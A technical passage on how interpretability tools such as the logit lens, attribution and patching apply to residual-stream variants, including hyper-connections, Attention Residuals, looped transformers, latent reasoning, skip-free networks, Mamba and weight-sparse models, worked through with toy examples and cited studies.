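Peng and colleagues interpret the high recovery from stream 0 and from stream 2 as redundancy, meaning that either could largely replace the other. High recovery alone can't establish that, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each add the same amount to the same logits, removing both produces four times the divergence of removing one. Restoring either then recovers 75%, even though both contributions are necessary to get the original logits.

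The differences within pairs are stronger evidence. Stream 1 recovered less than its partner in all three of its pairs. This would have been hard to predict from the vectors alone, because streams with similar representations could still differ in how much they affected the output.

The researchers also patched one stream at a time, using prompts that differed by a single word. Streams 0 and 2 affected the predictions more than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 continued to affect them well into the middle layers. Only 65 of 21,919 prompts passed the initial check for factual recall, too few for a test based on correct answers. The results therefore show which streams change the predictions, but not which ones carry a particular fact.

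### Lenses for several streams

The logit lens needs one vector, but a model with four streams has several it could use. In the toy example, the streams after the head are (1, 8) and (1, 0). Read separately, the first gives B a probability of over 99.9%, while the second gives A 73%. If the model stopped there, with equal final weights, it would predict from the average of the two streams, (1, 4), so the lens should use that vector. It gives B 95%, as in the original toy model.

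The same reasoning extends the logit lens to any mHC model. The ordinary version amounts to setting every later write to zero, and here the vector that would remain is

r B_(L−1) … B_l X_l

An analyst can calculate the lens reading using the later mixing weights from the same run. Those weights come from layers the lens is supposed to leave out, so unless the mixing cancels, the reading can reflect something the model computed in those layers.

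Reading each stream separately tests whether the streams hold different predictions. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, tried this on OLMo-2-1B, which they converted to four streams after its original training. They froze the model's own weights and trained only the weights that connect its layers to the streams. When the model was confident of its answer, the four readings did not specialise. The effect of removing one stream at a time varied between prompts, and there was little sign of a dominant stream.

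This is limited evidence about models such as DeepSeek-V4. Before the conversion, OLMo-2-1B had learned to write along directions its unembedding could read, and the conversion began with four identical copies of its stream. A model trained with several streams from the start might store information in ways the logit lens misses.

Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues found that the training objective can determine whether streams specialise. When both search objectives used an average of all the streams, the streams remained very similar throughout. When each objective had its own two streams, cosine similarity between the two pairs fell to about 0.26 in the final layers but stayed at about 0.99 within each pair. Researchers can therefore infer little about a stream's contents from its number alone, unless training has given that stream a separate role.

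Fitting a Jacobian lens requires deciding whether to include changes in the weights that control reads and writes. A small change to one stream changes the later reads and writes directly, and also changes these weights. An ordinary derivative includes both effects, while treating the weights as constants leaves only the direct effect.

*DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* includes two lenses for the model, one fitted with ordinary derivatives and the other with the mHC weights held constant, each on 25 prompts. The second lens also changes how derivatives pass through the normalisations, the MLPs and the router that selects experts, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of holding the mHC weights constant. The files don't include scores.

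### How Attention Residuals work

Hyper-connections combine earlier outputs into a fixed number of streams, whereas Attention Residuals store the outputs and let each layer weigh them afresh. Let v_0 be the embedding and v_i the output of layer i. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, write the input to layer l as

a_l = Σ_(i<l) α_(l,i) v_i

α_(l,i) = exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_i)) / Σ_(j<l) exp(q_l · RMSNorm(v_j))

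Each layer has a learned query, q_l, which is the same for every input. The weights are positive and add up to one, and they still depend on the input because the outputs v_i do. The layer normalises a_l and computes its own output, which the model stores as a new source for later layers. This happens separately at each token position.

An ordinary residual stream is nearly a special case of attention over layers. If q_l is zero, every source has the same weight, so a_l is the plain sum divided by the number of sources. The layer's normalisation then cancels the division. Luo and colleagues start training with all the queries at zero, so the weights are equal at first and become unequal during training.

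Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so one version divides the layers into groups and stores only the sum of each group's outputs. (Its designers call these groups blocks, but each can contain several of the attention–MLP pairs otherwise called blocks.) *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes each layer in this version as drawing on the embedding, the sums of the finished groups, and the running sum of its own group. Kimi's published architecture diagram for K3 shows this version, with the embedding and earlier groups as sources.

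Grouping layers reduces the benefit of Attention Residuals. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) reports a loss of 1.762 when every output is stored. Groups of two layers raised the loss by 0.008, and groups of four raised it by 0.011.

### Lenses and attribution without a running total

In a standard transformer, the residual stream after block 40 contains everything the model has written so far. K3 has no such vector. The input to its next layer is a selection made for that layer, and may leave out something the output uses later.

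If the model also uses a learned query to combine its sources before the unembedding, the natural replacement for the logit lens is to apply that query to the sources that exist so far. Applying the final normalisation and unembedding to the resulting mixture gives what the model would predict if it stopped at that point. With equal weights, this is the ordinary logit lens.

Adding a vector to a_l changes only the input to layer l. No skip connection carries the vector forward, so it reaches later layers only through layer l's output. To steer the model or swap one concept for another from that point on, an analyst would have to edit the stored sources instead.

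Direct logit attribution carries over more easily. With the output's weights frozen at α_i, the attribution of source i is

α_i (u_t · G v_i / σ)

In the grouped version, all layers in a group share the same α, so the group's attribution still splits exactly into one term per layer. The weights also show how strongly each later layer draws on each source, which a plain sum does not.

A source with a large weight may still contribute little. The formula normalises each source before comparing it with the query, so the weight depends on the source's direction, not its length. A source with a weight of 0.1 and a length of 50 adds more to the mixture than one with a weight of 0.5 and a length of 5. The layer also may not read the source's direction, so a chart of depth weights can't replace attribution.

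### Path patching and weights that respond

Path patching is easier when the model stores every output separately, because an analyst can replace one output for a single later layer without subtracting it from a sum. But the replacement also changes the attention weight on that source, so the analyst has to decide whether to let the weight change or hold it fixed.

Suppose a model with Attention Residuals produces the toy model's three writes: (1, 0) from the embedding, (0, 4) from the head and (2, 0) from the MLP. The output's query gives more weight to writes that point towards B, so the weights are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In the table, the head's write changes while the other two stay fixed.

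| Head's write | Depth weights | Mixture | After dividing by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4), unchanged | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | (0.75, 2) | (0.35, 0.94) |
| Zero, weights frozen | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | (0.75, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Zero, weights recomputed | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0, −4), weights frozen | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | (0.75, −2) | (0.35, −0.94) |
| (0, −4), weights recomputed | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | (1.2, −0.8) | (0.83, −0.55) |

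Setting a source to zero gives the same normalised result whether the attention weights are frozen or recomputed, because recomputing the softmax scales the weights of all the remaining sources by the same factor, which normalisation removes. Replacing the source with a different vector gives different results, because recomputing also changes the source's weight relative to the others. Freezing the weights tests the effect of the source's content alone, while recomputing them also includes the effect of the change in its weight.

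This shortcut for zeros doesn't work for a single layer inside a group. Removing that layer's write usually changes the direction of the group's sum, and so changes the group's weight relative to the others. An analyst patching a single layer of K3 has to make the choice even when the replacement is zero.

### What developers have measured across depth

The measurements of Attention Residuals in these design papers mostly concern the depth weights. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, found that the largest weight fell to about 0.2 in the deep layers of a 28-block model, so no source stood out clearly. They call this routing collapse, although 0.2 is still well above the weight of about 0.04 that each of 28 sources would have if all were weighted equally.

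Unlike the formula above, their version used running totals as sources. These overlap heavily from one layer to the next, so the softmax had little to distinguish. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) agrees with González-Martínez and colleagues that the original design uses the separate outputs. The choice also seems to affect performance. A model with about a billion parameters did worse than a standard transformer when its sources were running totals, while the same researchers' multi-head study found a clear gain with separate outputs. The 0.2 figure is therefore weak evidence about K3.

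The Qwen team looked beyond the weights and estimated how much each layer's output contributes to each later layer's input. Their design has four branches that layers read from and write to through gates, with no mixing between branches. Nearby layers tend to contribute most in any residual network, so the team subtracted that pattern by comparing with a reference model. A few specific paths remained, and most carried outputs from early linear-attention layers to much later full-attention layers. Linear attention uses less compute than full attention and has a fixed-size memory. The measurement shows where the extra branches are useful, but confirming that a layer depends on a large contribution still requires an intervention.

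### Variants that change the algebra

The multi-head version of Attention Residuals makes attribution harder. It divides the vector's coordinates into slices and gives each slice its own depth weights, so a layer might take the first slice mainly from layer 3 and the second mainly from layer 20. An earlier write is therefore no longer scaled by a single number when it reaches a later layer. Each slice has its own multiplier, so the write can change direction. For example, a write of (1, 1) with multipliers of 0.8 and 0.2 arrives as (0.8, 0.2).

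Frozen weights still give an exact sum, since multiplying each slice by a constant is linear. But rotating the whole stream would move content between slices with different weights, so the choice of coordinates is now arbitrary only within each slice. Luo and colleagues found that the slices of their billion-parameter model used different weights, with some differing from the average by as much as 0.28, compared with 0.067 for random queries.

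Two other variants keep the ordinary residual stream and add a second path for information. In *Delta Attention Residuals*, each layer reads the stream plus a weighted selection of earlier changes to it, then adds its output to the stream as usual. At 7.6 billion parameters, this lowered perplexity from 17.43 to 16.00. González-Martínez and colleagues add a separate memory that layers can query, and report lower perplexity than a standard transformer, mHC or Attention Residuals at 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

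In both cases, the stream is still a plain sum of the layers' outputs, so an analyst can apply the logit lens and split the stream by component as before. Tracing a layer's input takes more work because the input also includes whatever the second route supplied. No model of K3's size uses either variant, but the results suggest that a model can give layers selective access to earlier outputs and still keep the running total.

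## Looped layers, missing skips and models built to be decomposed

A looped transformer sends the residual stream through the same blocks several times before it predicts a token, which adds computation steps without adding parameters. Kahn (2026) reported in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that OpenAI had used the technique in part of its Astra model. According to a Chinese-language explainer, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's chief scientist says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

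Interpretability researchers have mostly studied two smaller open models. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes Ouro, whose 2.6-billion-parameter version runs a stack of 48 blocks four times. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, runs two opening blocks once, loops through four middle blocks many times, then runs two closing blocks, called the coda, once. The loop starts from random noise and receives the opening blocks' output on every pass, which is called input injection.

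### One component, many writes

If a loop only adds to the stream, the final state is still the embedding plus every write, but each component now writes once per pass. A head writes to the same subspace each time, but it usually writes a different vector because the stream it reads has changed. It can also read what it wrote on an earlier pass.

Suppose the toy model runs its MLP twice. The first pass reads (1, 4) and writes (2, 0), and the second reads (3, 4) and writes (4, 0). A's logit is 7, and direct logit attribution assigns 2 of that to the first pass and 4 to the second.

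| MLP passes removed | A's logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 |
| First | 3 | 4 |
| Second | 3 | 4 |
| Both | 1 | 6 |

Without the first pass, the second reads (1, 4) and computes what the first would have. The effect of removing the MLP therefore depends on which passes it is removed from.

Many looped models also change the stream between passes. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, write the update with input injection as

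x_(k+1) = M x_k + N e + R_k

where e is the injected input, M and N are learned matrices, and R_k is everything the blocks add on pass k. A write w therefore arrives n passes later as M^n w, and its attribution becomes u_t · G M^n w / σ. In a Llama model that its developers converted to a looped one, the largest eigenvalue of M has size 0.48. Even in the direction that fades most slowly, only about 5% of a write remains on the direct route after four more passes.

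Ouro and Huginn don't fit this equation exactly because they normalise the stream itself, which rescales every earlier write. Freezing the normalisation divisors makes the sum exact for a single prompt, as it does when layer outputs are normalised.

Blayney and colleagues found that the stream in Huginn, the converted Llama and a third model, Parcae, soon settles into a cycle, so that after any given block it is nearly the same vector on every pass. The blocks still write to the stream, but they only replace what the transition between passes removes. For example, if a stream of 10 halves between passes and the blocks add 5 each time, it stays at 10. Attribution credits 5 to the last pass, 2.5 to the one before it and 1.25 to the one before that, although each added 5. A component's credit in such a model therefore depends partly on how recently it wrote.

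Ouro never settled, and to isolate the cause of such drift, Blayney and colleagues trained small models in which a single number replaced M. When the number was 1, which carries the stream forward unchanged, the stream kept growing and predictions worsened when the model ran for more passes than in training. When it was 0.25, the stream and the predictions both stayed stable. Carrying the stream forward as a plain running total makes it easiest to decompose, but in these models it was the option least suited to extra passes.

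*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) describes a related failure in which later passes overwrite correct intermediate results. Liu's design keeps a weighted summary of past states and learns how much of each new update to accept. A 7-million-parameter version solved 97.9% of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and kept improving beyond 20,000 steps. An analyst would have to include the summary's weights as frozen coefficients, much as with Attention Residuals.

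### Whether readouts change smoothly

An analyst can apply the logit lens to Ouro at the end of any pass. For Huginn, *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) notes that earlier states must first go through the coda to produce logits. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared decoding through the coda, the "coda lens", with the ordinary logit lens on 100 arithmetic questions, and neither lens showed smooth convergence on the answer.

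Instead, the readings fluctuated within every pass. After the first middle block, the logit lens gave mostly digits, while the coda lens gave words such as "answer". After the fourth, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits from the same vector. The fourth block's output has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda, which may explain why it looks different.

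*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports a different result for the fourth block, after which the logit lens gave the next token its highest probability, not its lowest. Wang and Reid used chat prompts and averaged over all positions, whereas Lu and colleagues used arithmetic and read only the last position. The best place to read Huginn may therefore depend on the text.

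The jumps in Ouro's readings are easier to explain, because its training applies the unembedding at the end of every pass, so the stream has to be readable there. Wang and Reid found that at the ends of passes, the logit lens's top token matched the token the model went on to produce at 64% to 71% of positions, compared with only 1% to 7% in the middle of passes. Blayney and colleagues saw the same pattern in multiple-choice accuracy, which fell early in each later pass and then recovered.

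To fit the Jacobian lens, Wang and Reid treated each use of a block as a separate layer. A lens aimed at Ouro's final state showed almost only punctuation for the first three passes. They then fitted a separate lens aimed at the end of each pass. On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", these lenses showed "boots" and "footwear" in the first pass and "Italy" from the second onwards. The concept was present on both sides of a boundary between passes, but the average derivative did not map one representation to the other. Wang and Reid infer that each pass turns its results into something close to words, which the next pass re-encodes nonlinearly.

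In Huginn, each lens worked only for the one or two passes before its target. But reusing the weights reduces the fitting needed. Lenses aimed at the ends of passes 8 and 12 had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 at matching distances, so an analyst can fit one and use it for the others.

### Edits that later passes undo

Wang and Reid also swapped intermediate concepts, as Gurnee and colleagues had done in Claude, and counted how often the answer changed to fit the new concept.

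| Model | Where they made the swap | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, not looped | Middle layers | 42% |
| Ouro | Passes 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro | Pass 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | Pass 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | Pass 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | Last three lens windows | 13% |
| Huginn | Last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | Second-to-last window only | 3% |

When a swap in Ouro's second pass failed, the new answer had typically reached rank 7 by the end of that pass but then fell to rank 44, while the original returned to first place. The later passes had recomputed the original answer from the context. Swaps in the fourth pass failed because the original answer was already firmly established. Huginn's scores were low partly because it answered only 44% of these questions correctly even without an edit.

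The number of directions removed matters too. Removing one concept's direction in Ouro's second pass changed none of 42 correct answers, but removing ten directions left only six correct. Testing only the single direction would have suggested that the second pass doesn't matter.

Huginn seems to hold a concept such as "Tokyo" through all 16 passes by recomputing it on each one. When Wang and Reid cut off the injected input at pass 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about chance. When they injected a different prompt's input partway through, Huginn answered that prompt instead in all 30 trials. Patching the stream alone would therefore miss the injected input, which restores the old content on every pass. The study covers one model of each kind, and the two differ in training as well as design, so it can't show which behaviours come from looping.

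### Hidden vectors in place of words

A looped model still produces a token at the end of each forward pass, a step that latent reasoning models can skip. In the Coconut method, the final hidden state at one position becomes the input embedding at the next, and the model takes several such steps before it writes an answer. CODI, a related method, first passes the vector through a small MLP (*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, 2026). Training doesn't directly specify what these vectors should contain, according to *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026).

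In ordinary generation, a decomposition can reasonably stop at the embedding, because the embedding is a fixed vector for a known token. With gpt-oss-120b's vocabulary, the choice of token passes at most 17.6 bits to the next step. (Attention can also reach earlier positions, but it does so through heads, which a decomposition includes.) A vector fed back as the next input can carry far more, and it is itself a sum of writes from the previous step.

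Suppose the toy model feeds its final state (3, 4) back as the next embedding. This time the head writes nothing and the MLP adds (4, 0), so A's logit is 7. Decomposing this step alone attributes 3 of those points to the embedding, but 2 of the 3 came from the MLP one step earlier. With Coconut, an analyst can replace the embedding with the earlier sum and continue the decomposition, as long as any normalisation between the steps is frozen. CODI's extra MLP adds another nonlinear function at every step.

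Zhang (2026), in *Recurrent Looped Transformer*, proposes a decoder that carries its final hidden state across every token of the prompt and response. With L decoder blocks, a path after t tokens can run through tL block applications. Zhang says that gains in reasoning have not yet been established. The fed-back vector is a natural target for interventions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) perturbs Coconut's vectors to compare them with written reasoning steps.

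### Networks without skip connections

Transformers can train without skip connections, but usually less well. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) cites work in which transformers with neither skip connections nor normalisation needed about five times as many training iterations to match standard ones, even with modified attention. It also cites a finding that vision transformers fail to train without the skips around attention, but do only modestly worse without those around MLPs. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) found, in a small test on classifying film reviews, that models with 2, 6 and 10 layers all had higher training error without skips.

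Careful initialisation has since narrowed the gap, though *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that very deep versions are still hard to train. The paper's models had few extreme activations, which makes them easier to store at low precision. Some designers now remove skips on purpose. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) removes them from the encoder of an image generator so that deeper blocks don't have to preserve everything the decoder needs. The decoder reads features from several depths directly.

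Without skips, direct logit attribution covers only the last layer, because earlier layers don't add terms to the final state. Removing only the skips around MLPs has almost the same result, because each MLP's output then replaces everything before it. The logit lens is no longer justified, because an intermediate layer need not use the unembedding's directions. Path patching can test only links between neighbouring layers. Activation patching still works, and the tuned and Jacobian lenses also work in principle, because they translate each layer separately.

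### State-space models

Mamba replaces attention but keeps the additive stream. In place of heads and MLPs, each block combines a short convolution, a gate and a state-space module, which carries a fixed-size memory s along the text:

s_i = D_i s_(i−1) + B_i x_i

y_i = C_i s_i

The model computes D_i, B_i and C_i from the input. If an analyst holds these fixed, y_i is a weighted sum over earlier positions, where x_j has the coefficient C_i D_i … D_(j+1) B_j. This product serves as both the attention weight and the value matrix of an attention head. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so direct logit attribution and the logit lens apply as before.

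*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) adapted activation patching to Mamba, but found that methods that patch particular attention paths did not transfer as easily. One likely reason is that Mamba's memory blends all earlier positions, so there is no separate attention link to cut.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tested a 370-million-parameter Mamba on the task from the GPT-2 name-mover study and found a circuit, using a version of attribution patching that separates edges by position. It also cites earlier work in which the tuned lens transferred. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) improved Mamba's performance by steering selected groups of activations, but leaves open whether the approach works in very large models.

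### Models built to be decomposed

Some researchers have designed models around the decomposition they want. John Hewitt, who disputes that the residual stream is linear, introduced Backpack language models with colleagues in 2023. A Backpack learns several "sense vectors" for each word, which don't depend on context. It represents each position as a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far:

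o_i = Σ_j Σ_s α_ijs c_s(word j)

The logits are a linear function of o_i, so each sense of each word makes an exact contribution to them, and changing a sense vector has a predictable effect wherever the weights α_ijs stay the same. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million. However, an ordinary transformer computes α_ijs, so the hard part is explaining how it does that.

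OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers keep the usual architecture but force most of the weights to zero during training, so each neuron has only a few connections. This also gives the residual stream a privileged basis, because rotating the stream would fill in the zeros, whereas a standard model's weights would stay equally dense. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns a 2 × 2 matrix whose only nonzero entry is a 1 in the top-left corner into one with four entries of 0.5. Training for sparsity therefore favors features that line up with coordinates.

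*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) searched for the smallest circuit that could do each of a set of simple tasks. At similar pretraining loss, the weight-sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Activations in the residual stream also became sparser as the weights became sparser.

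A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), tested single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had an interpretable role, far more than in dense models such as Pythia-70M.

Comparing models at equal loss hides much of the disadvantage of sparse weights. At a given size, sparser weights make a model less capable, so a sparse model must be larger to match a denser model's loss. OpenAI's researchers had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

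They also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model with "bridges", linear maps that convert between its stream and the dense model's at each layer, so that a mixture of sparse and dense layers still predicts text well. An analyst could then find a feature in the sparse model and use a bridge to map it into the dense model. As with the GPT-2 models without LayerNorm, the analyst would still have to test the finding by intervening on the original model.
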